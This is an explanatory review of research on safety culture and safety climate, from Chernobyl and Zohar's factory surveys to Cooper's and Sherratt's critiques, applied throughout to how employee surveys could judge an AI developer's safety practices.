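# Safety culture and safety climate: the dispute over the distinction and what it means for judging AI developers

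## What safety culture and safety climate mean, and where the terms came from

Safety culture and safety climate both describe how people's beliefs, habits and perceptions help keep dangerous work safe. The Dutch safety researcher Frank Guldenmund defined safety culture as the aspects of an organisation's culture that affect attitudes and behaviour related to risk (quoted in Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2017, *Safety Culture*). Safety climate is the shared perception among members of an organisation or group of how much priority safety has there, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Investigators have blamed weak safety culture for disasters at nuclear plants, refineries and oil platforms. Climate surveys developed mostly in factories and on building sites. Researchers have long disputed how the two terms relate, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to judge a company,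 including a developer of advanced AI, by what its staff report about it.

Suppose that an AI developer surveys its employees, and four in five agree with the statement "Management would delay a product over a safety concern". The result could partly reflect the company's culture, because people who have worked there for some time know what matters there. Or it could measure employees' current impression of management's priorities. That impression might be accurate and useful to know without showing what the company takes for granted when a deadline is close and a rival is ahead. The figure alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right. Each interpretation comes from a research tradition with its own methods.

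### Climate first, then culture

Climate is an older word than culture in organisational research. Psychologists wanted a term for the general character of a workplace, which they thought might explain employees' performance and satisfaction, and they measured it by asking individual employees to describe the place. Guldenmund (2010) recounts in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* that the psychologist Robert Guion asked in 1973 whether a climate belonged to the organisation or only to the people describing it. Guion proposed having all members answer yes or no to statements about the organisation, and counting an attribute as real only if nearly everyone endorsed it, which probably meant more than four in five.

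A year later Lawrence James and Allan Jones distinguished psychological climate, which is one person's perception of the work environment, from organisational climate, which is an attribute of the organisation. The distinction is generally accepted, according to *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia. Each employee's answer to the AI developer's survey reflects psychological climate, so somebody has to combine a thousand such answers to describe the company. Researchers call this step aggregation, and it is not always justified. When Jones and James studied enlisted sailors on US Navy ships, they could justify an average for smaller units such as navigation or radio communication, where people worked under similar conditions, but not for a department or a whole ship.

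William Glick compared research on climate and culture in 1985. He traced climate research to social psychology, which preferred numerical data, and culture research to anthropology, which relied on observation and interviews. Culture researchers were also more interested in how a group keeps creating and reshaping what its members share.

Guldenmund describes how "culture" gradually replaced "climate" in this kind of work during the 1980s. "Climate" had started as the umbrella term for most of what gives an organisation its character. Because researchers had measured it through employees' perceptions and attitudes, it came to mean only those, and "culture" took over the broader meaning. Glick suspected that the substantive differences between the two would prove "more apparent than real".

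### Why safety research kept both words

In safety research, "culture" never fully replaced "climate", largely because the two terms came into use by different routes. In 1975 Benjamin Schneider argued that "organisational climate" was too loose a label and that researchers should study a climate *for* something, such as service. Safety fitted this approach well. Guldenmund found a paper on safety climate in a car plant from as early as 1951, but the current line of research began with Dov Zohar's 1980 survey of twenty Israeli factories, which treated climate as perceptions that workers share.

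The term "safety culture" came out of the response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A reactor there exploded during a test in April 1986, and Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August. In the week after the meeting, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), drew up the lessons. Its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), published by the IAEA, attributed the root cause to the "human element" and concluded that formal procedures needed a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement them, but it did not define the term. It called for better training, audits to prevent complacency, and a permanent awareness among all staff of what a deviation from procedure might lead to.

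INSAG revised its account in 1992, removing some of the evidence for that conclusion. According to Reiman and Rollenhagen, the chief engineer turned out to have approved some of the supposed violations, and other hazardous actions had broken no rule because no procedure covered them. INSAG now placed more of the blame on the weaknesses of the reactor type and on poor communication among designers, operators and regulators. Reiman and Rollenhagen think this made a deficient safety culture an even more reasonable explanation, because the failures ran through the whole system. A sceptic might find it suspicious that the explanation was kept after some of the evidence for it proved wrong.

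By then the term had spread. Glendon and Stanton note in *Perspectives on safety culture* that the official inquiries into the King's Cross underground fire and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster both used it. INSAG defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which establishes that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". (Reiman and Rollenhagen mistakenly place this wording in the 1986 report.) This definition describes an ideal, so a plant that neglected safety would hardly have a safety culture at all, whereas on Guldenmund's definition every organisation has one, good or bad.

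INSAG also saw that safety culture would be hard to judge because dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, so it told assessors to look for tangible signs of them. One sign, close to the AI developer's survey question, is that managers show staff they will put safety before production, for instance when discussing a restart that safety work has delayed. But INSAG expected everyone in the industry to insist that "this is what we do already", so it used records as well as conversations. These records included the number of pending work orders, how long safety systems were out of service, and how thoroughly a plant reviewed its own incidents.

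Safety climate thus came from psychology, along with a questionnaire to measure it, while safety culture came from accident investigation and had official backing. According to Reiman and Rollenhagen, those who developed the idea of safety culture in the following years drew more on general writing about organisational culture than on the existing climate studies. The methods soon converged, though. Guldenmund compared sixteen definitions from 1980 to 1997, nine of climate and seven of culture. The climate definitions tended to refer to perceptions and the culture definitions to attitudes, but most of the researchers gave employees a questionnaire, whichever term they preferred.

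### Schein's three levels

Researchers who wanted "culture" to mean more than questionnaire answers often turned to Edgar Schein, an American organisational psychologist who divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are its visible products, such as meetings, reports, equipment and routines. Espoused values are those that members state or that appear in official documents, whether or not members act on them. Basic assumptions, the deepest level, are beliefs so taken for granted that members rarely notice them. A group acquires these assumptions when a way of solving its problems works well enough that members stop seeing it as a choice. The group then teaches the assumptions to newcomers as the correct way to see things.

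The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 can illustrate all three of Schein's levels. Reiman and Rollenhagen summarise an analysis by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose findings fit the levels well. The launch day was exceptionally cold. Beforehand, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, about the danger that the cold would stop rubber seals in the boosters from working. The teleconference was an artefact, and it looked reassuring. The espoused value was that safety had priority. Few people examined the underlying assumptions. Staff regarded the pressure to launch more often as a matter of workload that did not compete with safety, and they had come to accept earlier warning signs as part of normal work. The launch went ahead, the shuttle broke up after 73 seconds, and all seven crew members died.

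The presidential commission on the accident accused NASA of letting cost and schedule override safety, which would mean NASA did not act on the value it espoused. Vaughan's account is more troubling for anyone who relies on surveys, because she found that safety remained a priority among the people in the field. If someone had asked them a year earlier whether managers would delay a launch over a safety concern, many might sincerely have said yes.

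Researchers who follow Schein therefore distrust direct questions about a culture's core assumptions. Members cannot report assumptions they do not notice, so an outsider has to infer them from the artefacts and espoused values. It helps to compare the group with one that takes different things for granted. Regular behaviour does not prove a shared assumption, since circumstances alone can produce it. Guldenmund places the attitudes that questionnaires record at the level of espoused values, which makes climate the measurable surface of culture. He adds that the underlying assumptions need not be about safety.

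### What a climate questionnaire is

A climate questionnaire lists statements about work, and employees mark on a scale how far they agree with each one. Its makers usually take topics from earlier literature, write statements about them, test these on a small group and then survey the workforce. Glendon and Stanton describe a questionnaire that started with more than 300 statements and ended with 58, which employees rate on a nine-point scale.

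Someone who gives 6, 7 and 8 to three statements about procedures has an average score of 7 for procedures, and the average of everyone's scores is the group's climate level. Groups with the same climate level can differ in climate strength, which is how closely their members agree. For example, a group of ten people who all answer 5 has the same climate level as a group in which five answer 1 and five answer 9, but its climate strength is higher.

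Researchers look for factors, which are groups of answers that vary together, instead of reporting 58 separate results. If employees who rate the training highly also tend to rate communication highly, the two answers probably have something in common. A statistical procedure called factor analysis sorts the statements into such groups, and the researcher then names each one. Glendon and Stanton's questionnaire has eight factors, including work pressure, relationships, and communication and training. Staff at an industrial organisation completed it in 1994, and a later sample did so in 1997. Seven of the eight scores had improved by then, but work pressure was still a problem.

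Studies of safety climate have found different sets of factors. Brown and Holmes tested Zohar's questionnaire on American workers in 1986 and found that three factors fitted the answers better than his eight. In 1991, Dedobbeleer and Béland put nine questions to construction workers and found two factors, management's commitment to safety and the workers' own involvement in it. The ILO Encyclopaedia article leaves open whether the drop from three to two came from different questions or a better statistical method. Management's commitment to safety is the factor most often found in reviews of these studies, according to Reiman and Rollenhagen, so the AI developer's question about delaying a product is a typical climate question.

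### Two things, two depths or two methods

What the answers show depends on what "culture" and "climate" mean, and they may refer to two different things. Göran Ekvall distinguished them in 1983, defining culture as shared beliefs and values, and climate as common characteristics of behaviour and expressed feeling that are related to culture but distinguishable from it. Zohar also treats climate as a separate construct, but defines it by shared perceptions. On his view, if the agreement of four in five employees holds up within the groups that work together, it shows how much priority they see management give to safety, and this is informative even without an underlying culture to explain it.

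In Guldenmund's view, safety culture and safety climate are two depths of one thing. If so, the survey result is evidence about the culture, but only from near the surface, and someone still has to work out which assumptions produced it. Quite different assumptions could produce the same percentage, as the shuttle engineers' sincere concern for safety suggests.

The difference between culture and climate may lie mostly in how people study organisations. Glendon and Stanton propose, as a guide, that a researcher who uses only a questionnaire is measuring some aspect of climate, while one who combines several methods may be reaching other parts of the culture. They still regard culture as the deeper concept. Glick went further and doubted that psychologists using scales and anthropologists using field notes were studying very different things. If he was right, the dispute over the AI developer's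 survey is more about whether a questionnaire is a good enough method than about what underlies the answers.

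## Zohar's view: climate is a construct of shared perceptions

In 1980 Dov Zohar tested whether workers' answers to a questionnaire could describe their factory and not just the workers themselves. He wrote 40 items about workplace safety and gave them to workers in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Some items concerned the status of safety officers and committees, and others concerned whether working safely helped someone's chances of promotion or their standing among colleagues. These are features of the workplace, so a worker who found the safety rules tiresome could still report accurately that the company promoted people who followed them.

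Workers in the same company tended to agree, and Zohar took their average answer as the company's climate level. Safety inspectors tended to judge safety programmes more effective in companies with a higher level. Of his eight dimensions, the two that did most to determine the level were how workers perceived management's attitude to safety and how relevant they thought safety was to production in general. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) quotes Zohar's definition of safety climate as a "molar and unified set of cognitions" about the safety aspects of an organisation. "Molar" here means that workers form one overall picture of the organisation.

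The inspectors' judgements gave Zohar a check from outside the workforce, which a questionnaire alone cannot provide. But 20 companies are a small sample, and inspectors and workers might both have been swayed by the same visible signs, such as a busy safety committee. A good rating for a safety programme also does not show that a company has a low injury rate.

### Reading priorities from conflicts

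Agreement among workers does not explain what they are perceiving or how they arrive at the same view. Zohar developed an answer over the following decades, and he and Gil Luria presented it with a large test in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (2005). According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, employees encounter thousands of events, practices and procedures, which they perceive in related sets. Many of these contradict each other, and Zohar and Luria argue that employees cope by looking for a pattern that shows the organisation's real priorities.

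Workers can learn little about managers' priorities from a single rule. For example, a rule that everyone must wear goggles does not show whether a supervisor would stop the line when the goggles run out. Workers find that out when safety and output conflict, which happens daily in manufacturing. Safe plants may well be more productive in the long run, but workers still have to choose between speed and precaution in the moment. So they watch what managers do in such conflicts and infer which behaviour managers will reward and support.

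On this theory, climate concerns the priority managers give safety in practice, and their declarations matter only so far as they act on them. Zohar and Luria add that climate is not an objective assessment of procedures. A company with excellent procedures could have a poor climate if its managers dropped them whenever work fell behind schedule. Climate should also affect behaviour, because employees who know what managers reward can predict the consequences of working safely or quickly.

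Suppose the AI developer has a rule that no model is released until a safety team has finished testing it. In March a project runs late, and its manager tells the testers to finish after the release, then does the same in May and July. The manager publicly thanks the engineer who met the deadline and gives duller work to the one who insisted on the full tests. The rule is still in force, and the chief executive still praises it at company meetings. By August the team has learned that meeting the release date takes priority over testing. If its members answer candidly, they will give their manager a low score for putting safety ahead of schedule, even if they believe the chief executive is sincere.

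A single waiver, for a reason everyone accepted, would probably have taught the team much less. Zohar and Luria hold that a practice shapes climate only if it is unequivocal and stable. They cite their 2004 study of army field units, in which they examined what supervisors decided when safety conflicted with the mission. The share of decisions that favoured safety predicted the unit's climate level, and the consistency of decisions across situations predicted its climate strength. On this theory, low agreement within a team is informative because it may mean that the manager sends mixed signals.

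Employees work this out together by comparing what they have seen. Zohar and Luria regard this as essential because a workplace has too many conflicting cues for one person to interpret alone. Talking about the cues helps turn employees' separate impressions into a shared one.

Under this theory, the AI developer's survey statement, "Management would delay a product over a safety concern", is about the right kind of conflict, one between safety and schedule. But employees can answer from experience only if they have seen such a conflict or heard from colleagues who have. At a company where no safety concern has ever threatened a launch date, they have little to go on except what management says, and their agreement may show only that they have all heard the same message.

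### One company, many climates

Zohar's early work described whole companies, but his later model separates the company from the work groups inside it. Senior managers set policies and procedures, and supervisors turn these into instructions for particular situations. Supervisors have discretion, partly because no set of procedures covers everything and partly because some procedures conflict. They also get on better with some workers than with others, and have their own beliefs about which rules matter.

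Employees can therefore hold two perceptions at once, one of the priority that top management gives to safety and one of the priority that their direct supervisor gives to it. A researcher should average the answers about top management across the whole company and the answers about supervisors within each group, provided that people agree closely enough in each case. A company-wide average of the answers about supervisors would hide the differences between groups that the model predicts.

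Company policy still limits how far supervisors can depart from it, so group climates should resemble the company's climate without matching it. Zohar and Luria suggest that managers at every level interpret the policy before passing priorities on to the people below them. Supervisors whose bosses care about safety will apply the procedures more diligently. The 2005 study measured only the top and bottom of this chain.

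The model also predicts that group climate matters more for behaviour than company climate. Top management mostly affects workers through pay rises, annual reviews and transfers, which come rarely and late. A supervisor can praise or criticise someone within minutes, or give them a better shift the next day. People tend to give more weight to frequent and immediate consequences, even when this serves them badly in the long run. So Zohar and Luria expected company climate to affect safety behaviour through group climate.

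Zohar had turned to work groups five years earlier, in a 2000 paper on group climate and "microaccidents", or minor injuries, in manufacturing jobs. Zohar and Luria cite it among several studies showing that groups within one organisation develop distinctive climates, which influence outcomes there. They also drew on its questionnaire when they wrote their own.

### The test in 36 plants

The 2005 study covered 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized plants, which made metal goods, food, plastics or chemicals. Workers filled in the questionnaires anonymously during work hours, with the researchers supervising. The response rate was 88 per cent.

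Each worker answered 27 items about top management and 27 about their direct superior, on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of the items overlapped, so Zohar and Luria kept 16 of each for the analysis. One item about management was "Reacts quickly to solve the problem when told about safety hazards". Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments. They used a checklist of nine kinds of behaviour, such as machine handling and the use of protective equipment, and recorded the percentage that was safe, which averaged about 66 per cent. In the same period, a senior safety inspector audited each plant for hazards such as noise, fire and toxic materials.

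Plants with a better company climate did better in the inspector's audit, with a correlation of 0.46 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). Groups with a better group climate behaved more safely, with a correlation of 0.38. The two climates correlated with each other at 0.41, so they were clearly related but far from identical, as the model predicted.

Zohar and Luria ran three analyses to test whether company climate affected safe behaviour through group climate. Each analysis allowed for how risky the plant's technology and materials were. Company climate predicted safe behaviour, but accounted for only about 5 per cent of the differences between groups. It also predicted group climate, accounting for about 16 per cent of the variation. When they used both climates together to predict behaviour, group climate was a strong predictor and the effect of company climate was no longer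 statistically significant. This model accounted for about 19 per cent of the differences in behaviour. They concluded that company climate affected behaviour only through group climate (complete mediation).

This is probably the study's most useful finding for judging a company. It suggests that senior managers' commitment reaches the shop floor only to the extent that supervisors pass it on. An outsider who asks employees only about senior managers might get an accurate answer and still misjudge how the work is done.

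The word "complete" may overstate the result, because an effect that is no longer significant may be small without being zero. The comparison also put company climate at a disadvantage. Every group in a plant shares the same company climate, so it cannot explain why two groups in one plant behave differently. Workers also described both climates in the same sitting. Observers recorded behaviour afterwards, which helps, but nobody had measured it beforehand, so members of a group that already worked safely, for whatever reason, might have given their supervisor some of the credit.

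The questionnaire also separated enacted from declared priority less well than the theory requires. Zohar and Luria deliberately included items about talk, such as whether the supervisor "frequently talks about safety issues throughout the work week", alongside items about action. Answers to the two kinds of item were so closely related that Zohar and Luria treated all the items as one scale. Managers who talk about safety may usually act on it too, or workers may form a general opinion of a manager and answer every item from it. Either way, a high score in this study reflects talk as well as action. The group questionnaire also had no negatively worded items, because workers had been reluctant to answer them. Their absence could make it harder to detect a supervisor whom the group privately distrusts.

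### Where groups depart from the company

Of the groups whose climate differed from their company's by at least one standard deviation (a common measure of how far scores spread), 84 per cent had a better climate than the company as a whole. Zohar and Luria take this to mean that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter about safety than company policy, at least while it does not cost too much, and are less tolerant of supervisors who are laxer. That is plausible, but the items about top management differ from those about supervisors, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare directly. Across the whole sample, the average group score was lower than the average company score, at 3.37 against 3.69.

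Zohar and Luria also asked workers how repetitive and how closely regulated their jobs were, with items such as "There is only one way to do my work". Group climate followed company climate more closely where work was routine, presumably because detailed procedures leave a supervisor less to decide. They also report that climates varied less from group to group in plants with more formal procedures, or with stronger agreement about top management. But those correlations were only -0.24 and -0.19, which could easily arise by chance with 36 plants.

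Research and engineering teams can do most of their work in more than one way, so their managers have a lot of discretion. If the finding about routine work carries over to other industries, employees' opinion of the chief executive would be a poorer guide to what happens in a particular team at an AI developer than on a bottling line. A study of production workers can't show this, but the reasoning behind the model suggests it.

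### What Zohar says about culture

Zohar treats climate as a construct of its own, but he still has a use for deeper culture. He and David Hofmann discussed the two concepts together in a 2012 handbook chapter. Ostroff, Kinicki and Muhammad, in *Organizational Culture and Climate*, draw on that chapter for the idea that climate is the lens through which the deep layers of culture can be understood.

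Climate represents the values that an organisation enacts, which employees can compare with the values it espouses. According to Ostroff and colleagues, Zohar and Hofmann hold that this comparison helps employees learn about the basic assumptions underlying those values. In the example of the late project, the espoused value is that testing comes first, but the enacted value is that the release date does. This gap might lead an engineer to suspect that people at the company assume they can always fix a model after release.

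Zohar therefore treats climate as a way to learn about deeper assumptions. He considers it a separate construct because he can define and measure it without knowing what those assumptions are. Similarly, a doctor can measure a fever without a theory of infection and still treat the fever as evidence of an infection.

Guldenmund places questionnaire answers at the level of espoused values, so a climate survey mostly collects what members say they believe in. Zohar, by contrast, thinks a well-designed survey collects what members have seen managers do, which is harder to fake than stated beliefs. Both agree that something lies deeper than the survey answers and that a survey does not measure it directly.

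Zohar is cautious when he compares climate with culture. In the 2005 paper, he and Luria write that the relation between company climate and group climates is "akin to" the relation between an organisation's culture and its subcultures, an analogy that does not make climate a layer of culture. Griffin and Curcuruto are less strict. They cite Zohar, among others, when they describe climate as a shared perception of the values, beliefs and principles that operate in an organisation, but they also accept that climate "might be regarded" as the surface of safety culture. Researchers can evidently adopt most of Zohar's definition and still describe culture as having a surface and deeper layers, much as Guldenmund does.

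Part of the disagreement is about words. Bergman and Payne (2018), in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, note that what the safety engineering literature calls "safety culture" corresponds to what organisational scientists call "climate", and they cite Zohar in support. So what a company calls a safety culture survey would usually be a climate survey under Zohar's definition.

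Ostroff and colleagues give a reason to distinguish culture from climate even if one believes that culture shapes climate. In their model, culture influences the practices that managers adopt, and employees form their perceptions of climate from those practices. Either step can go wrong. For example, the founders of the AI developer might sincerely take it for granted that safety comes first, but the company might have copied a rival's bonus scheme that pays teams for releasing on time. Employees would see the bonuses and might conclude that speed comes first. A survey of their perceptions would then give an accurate picture of the company's practices but a misleading one of its founders' assumptions. Such a case would be hard to explain if climate were simply the visible part of culture.

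### The case for independence

A researcher who uses Zohar's definition can say in advance what would count against a claim about climate. If members of a group disagree widely about the priority their supervisor gives to safety, the group has no shared climate. If groups under very different supervisors give the same answers, the questionnaire is probably not measuring what supervisors do. If the scores are unrelated to behaviour that other people observe, they have little practical use. Claims about basic assumptions are much harder to test, because observers have to infer the assumptions and may infer different ones from the same meetings and documents.

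Climate measures have passed such tests outside Zohar's own research. Beus and colleagues (2019) tested a new measure on five samples from several organisations, industries and cultural settings. One overarching factor accounted for the answers at both the individual and the work-group level. Group scores were related to the organisations' own records of incidents before and after the survey. The relation with past incidents was nearly twice as strong for groups as for individuals, as Zohar's emphasis on shared perceptions would suggest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

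Defining climate narrowly seems to help in predicting accidents. Griffin and Curcuruto report that earlier reviews had found more than fifty variables or themes in safety climate questionnaires. Some questionnaires mixed perceptions of the workplace with personal attitudes, beliefs about risk or sources of stress. In 2006, Sharon Clarke statistically combined the results of 22 studies in a meta-analysis and found that measures more clearly confined to perceptions tended to predict accidents better. This difference would have no obvious explanation if attitudes and perceptions were interchangeable signs of one underlying culture.

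The record is mixed, however. Cooper and Phillips, in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004), found a statistical link between climate scores and observed behaviour, but concluded that the path researchers usually assume, from climate to behaviour to accidents, is less clear-cut than it looks. The field also hasn't settled on a single instrument. Griffin and Curcuruto cite Zohar's own 2010 review of thirty years of research, together with other work, for the view that safety climate still lacked a comprehensive theory and a measure that everyone preferred. Nine years after Zohar's review, Beus and colleagues were still recommending their own measure for general adoption.

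Researchers who follow Schein could accept nearly all of this evidence without changing their view. They would say that Zohar has shown how to measure what employees perceive and that it matters, but has not explained why managers act as they do. Ostroff and colleagues similarly describe climate as the "what" of an organisation and culture as the "why". Measuring climate is enough to find out whether the developer's teams expect their managers to back them over a safety concern this year. Judging whether the managers would still do so after a rival had released a better model may also require understanding the culture.

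## Views that reject the choice between surface and separate construct

Guldenmund and Zohar disagree about how climate relates to culture, but both assume that the two differ enough for the question to make sense. Some researchers doubt this because they think "culture" and "climate" are two research traditions' names for the same thing. Others count climate as one part of a culture that also includes behaviour and management systems. Some critics would stop using the term "safety culture".

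### One phenomenon, two traditions

In *What is the difference between organizational culture and organizational climate?*, Daniel Denison (1996) compared the definitions, methods and starting theories of the two literatures. Glick had suspected eleven years earlier that culture and climate were much the same. Denison concluded more firmly that both literatures were about how social contexts arise in organisations and influence the people there.

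Like Glick, Denison found that culture and climate researchers differed in approach. Culture researchers tried to understand an organisation in its members' own terms, while climate researchers compared organisations on dimensions chosen in advance. Denison traced this difference partly to theory. Climate research drew on the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who treated a person and their environment as separable, so it was natural to think of managers as creating a climate and employees as working in it. Culture researchers more often held that members create the environment they live in.

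Researchers had begun to abandon these habits by the time Denison wrote, and this was his main evidence that the two groups were studying the same thing. Some culture researchers were using questionnaires to score organisations on standard dimensions, and their work looked much like earlier research on climate.

Safety research has also blurred the distinction between culture and climate. In 2022, Tappura and colleagues surveyed two firms about what they called safety culture, with questions on topics such as management's commitment, training and communication. Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell point out in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture* (2025) that this was in effect a safety climate survey. Zohar's theory is about climate but overlaps with culture, because it holds that employees help to create the climate when they compare what they have seen.

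Even if Denison is right, results from observation and from questionnaires are not interchangeable. Suppose one researcher sits in on an AI developer's release meetings for a year while another sends the staff a questionnaire. Both may be studying how the company treats safety when a deadline is close. The observer might learn that nobody ever proposes a delay, and why. But she could not easily tell whether the company is better or worse than its rivals, or how many of its teams resemble the ones she watched. The questionnaire could help answer both questions, though it would probably not reveal that nobody proposes delays.

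Guldenmund could accept much of Denison's argument and still speak of layers, because one phenomenon can have parts that are easy to see and parts that are not. But Denison's argument does undermine any conclusion drawn from the label "culture" or "climate" alone. An AI developer that reports the results of a "culture assessment" may have commissioned a year of observation or a ten-minute questionnaire, so readers need to know which method it used.

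### Climate as one part of culture

The psychologist Dominic Cooper accepts that climate differs from culture, but in *Towards a model of safety culture* (2000) he divides safety culture into psychological, behavioural and situational parts and places climate in the psychological part. He complains that researchers had used climate questionnaires as a substitute for measuring culture, although many definitions of culture also mention what people do and how the organisation manages safety.

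Cooper adapted the model from Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, in which people's thoughts, behaviour and surroundings all influence one another. For example, a company might introduce a simpler way to report faults. Staff then report more faults, managers learn from the reports that the equipment is less safe than they had thought, and they pay for more inspections. Here a change in the system alters behaviour, then perceptions, and then the system again. The sequence could equally have begun with a manager's worry. Cooper adds that each influence takes time to work and that some may be stronger than others. The design of a production line, for instance, may affect how someone works much more than their attitudes do.

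Each part has its own method of measurement:

- **Psychological:** a climate questionnaire records perceptions and attitudes. Interviews and discussion groups are an alternative.
- **Behavioural:** trained observers use a checklist to record the percentage of behaviour that is safe. Cooper says that two years of accident records often point to a fairly small number of behaviours involved in most of the accidents, and these go on the checklist. Managers can have a checklist too.
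- **Situational:** auditors examine policies, procedures and the rest of the safety management system, and inspectors check physical conditions such as noise, heat and light.

Cooper also wanted a single outcome for judging attempts to improve a culture. He proposed the "observable degree of effort" that all members put into improving safety every day, such as how often they challenge unsafe acts and how quickly they fix hazards. He preferred this to the accident rate, which can fall because a bonus scheme discourages people from reporting accidents. A site that really has no accidents also has no continuing accident data to show how well it is doing.

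At the AI developer, Cooper's approach would add two checks to the survey about delaying a product. Someone would count from the release records how often testing had finished before launch, and an auditor would find out whether the safety team can stop a release itself or has to persuade the head of product. Suppose testing finished on time for only half the launches and the safety team cannot stop a release. On Guldenmund's view, the survey has recorded an espoused value, and the next step is to ask what assumptions explain the gap between that value and practice. Cooper would say that the survey measured one part of the culture accurately and that the other two parts are poor.

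This is a practical advantage, because the company can change its release procedure without first working out what everyone takes for granted. The model also makes it harder for a company to pass off a good survey result as proof of a good culture.

Defining culture this broadly makes it explain less. If the release procedure and the testers' behaviour are both part of the culture, it is nearly circular to say that a weak culture caused the testers to skip tests. Cooper can avoid the circle by saying which part influenced which, for instance that the procedure gave the testers no time. But then the procedure explains the skipped tests, and "culture" adds little. The model was also untested when Cooper proposed it, and he wrote that nobody had yet examined empirically how climate interacts with an organisation's overall safety culture.

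### Cooper's evidence against the layers

Some researchers arrange Schein's three levels as layers, with basic assumptions at the bottom. Cooper objected that in such models influence runs only one way, from basic assumptions to values and from values to behaviour and artefacts. Psychologists have known for decades that changing what people do can also change their attitudes. Cooper thought his own model could incorporate the layered one, with questionnaires covering espoused values, observation covering behaviour and an audit covering basic assumptions.

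The last of these is doubtful. An audit examines policies and control systems, which Schein would class as artefacts. Cooper argues that an organisation's assumptions must show up in these artefacts. They probably do, but somebody still has to infer the assumptions from the artefacts.

Cooper was harsher sixteen years later in *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct* (2016), which states that the layered model "is not supported by the evidence" and that large studies support his own. BSMS Inc., a safety management firm, published the review, and Cooper is a pioneer of the behavioural safety programmes that do well in it. These ties don't justify dismissing the review, but they are a reason to check what the evidence was about.

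Most of the evidence concerns whether attitudes and climate predict injuries or behaviour. Cooper cites a review of 596 interventions in which changing the situation affected behaviour much more than trying to change attitudes did. He also cites a meta-analysis of 47 experiments in which moderate to large changes in people's intentions led to only small to moderate changes in their behaviour. Among 141 studies of safety climate, he found only 12 that tried to relate climate to recorded safety outcomes, and he found no published study that related values or norms to such outcomes.

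These are serious problems for anyone who hopes to prevent accidents by changing attitudes. But the layered model is a claim about where attitudes come from. Schein's followers expect espoused values to be a poor guide to behaviour, so a weak link between the two is roughly what the model predicts. Evidence against the model would have to come from a study that identified a group's basic assumptions independently and found that they made no difference to its values or practices. Cooper cites no such study. He classes values and norms as "missing in action", meaning that nobody has tested them against outcomes. His criticism that the layered model lacks support is fair in the sense that the relevant research is missing, but that is a weaker criticism than his wording suggests.

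Cooper's choice of studies also skews the result. He excludes those that relied on employees' own reports of accidents or behaviour, which is reasonable because the same person's optimism could affect both sets of answers. He also excludes studies, several of them Zohar's, that measured climate first and observed behaviour some months later, because he thinks both should be measured at the same time. That rule would also exclude Zohar and Luria's test in 36 plants. The rule is odd because Cooper's own model says that influences take time to work. Only three studies of climate and observed behaviour remained, and their results were mixed.

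The evidence for Cooper's own model has a similar gap. He cites studies in which accidents fell after organisations introduced safety management systems, including an international code for shipping, and others in which behavioural programmes reduced injuries. These studies suggest that the interventions work, but they do not show that perceptions, behaviour and systems all influence one another or together make up a culture.

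Cooper's complaint about direction does apply to the layered model, at least if the model is strictly one-way. Schein's own account is not one-way, because if assumptions come from solutions that worked, behaviour and its results shape the deepest layer too. A diagram with assumptions at the bottom leaves this out, and Cooper is right that readers may conclude that nothing changes until the assumptions do.

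### Giving up the term

Sherratt and colleagues, who study construction safety at the University of Colorado, want the field to stop using the term "safety culture". They quote the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's thesis that the term is "so confusing it should be abandoned". Researchers would then study its supposed components separately, each with a suitable method.

Sherratt and colleagues base part of their argument on how loosely safety culture is defined. Researchers have included values, norms, competencies, systems, managers and even customers in it, and if it includes everything related to safety, it is only another word for safety. Astronomers used to define planets by listing them, until they agreed on three rules that an object must satisfy. The rules excluded Pluto, but astronomers could then be sure they were talking about the same thing. Sherratt and colleagues doubt that safety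 culture will ever get such rules, because its usual components are just as vague. "Commitment", for example, has no accepted definition either.

They also accuse researchers of a fallacy of composition, wrongly inferring something about a whole from its parts. Good scores for training, rules and commitment do not add up to a good culture, just as a pile of bricks is not a wall. The objection applies to Cooper as well as to the makers of questionnaires, although Cooper could answer that he also cares about how the parts interact.

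Sherratt and colleagues sort existing research by what it can reveal. Some researchers look for policies and procedures. A 2024 study by Bautista-Bernal and colleagues judged safety culture from six facts in a corporate database, such as whether a company had a safety policy and a safety team. Companies that did these things had better safety and financial results, but a policy on file does not show that anyone follows it. Other researchers survey workers and learn their opinions. A few spend long enough inside an organisation to learn what safety means to the people there. Oswald and colleagues took part in construction work for three years and saw the different ways cost and production pressures challenged safety. Sherratt and colleagues think this last approach comes closest to culture, but it is expensive, few companies allow it, and its findings apply to one place and time.

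To find out how practitioners use the term, Sherratt and colleagues asked people in the North American construction industry one question, "What is safety culture?", and received 516 answers. Some described behaviour and procedures, but more described intangible things such as commitment. Six per cent said that they deliberately avoid the term. Because the respondents chose to take part, the percentages may not hold for the whole industry, and the researchers do not claim that they do. The answers still show that people who use the term at work can mean very different things by it.

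Regulators have nonetheless adopted the concept of safety culture. California, for example, requires utility companies to undergo safety culture assessments as part of their licensing. Sherratt and colleagues worry that such rules give false reassurance by implying that experts know what safety culture is and how to measure it. A government could create the same false reassurance if it required AI developers to demonstrate a good safety culture without specifying what counts as one.

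They suggest that researchers find out how many workers each supervisor oversees, how many hours supervisors work and how well trained they are, instead of asking workers whether supervisors are committed to safety. Researchers could then compare these facts with what workers say in a climate survey. A committed supervisor with too many people to watch will still miss things, and a company can reduce that workload more easily than it can change anyone's values. At the AI developer, researchers could ask how many models each safety tester has to examine and how many days they get for each.

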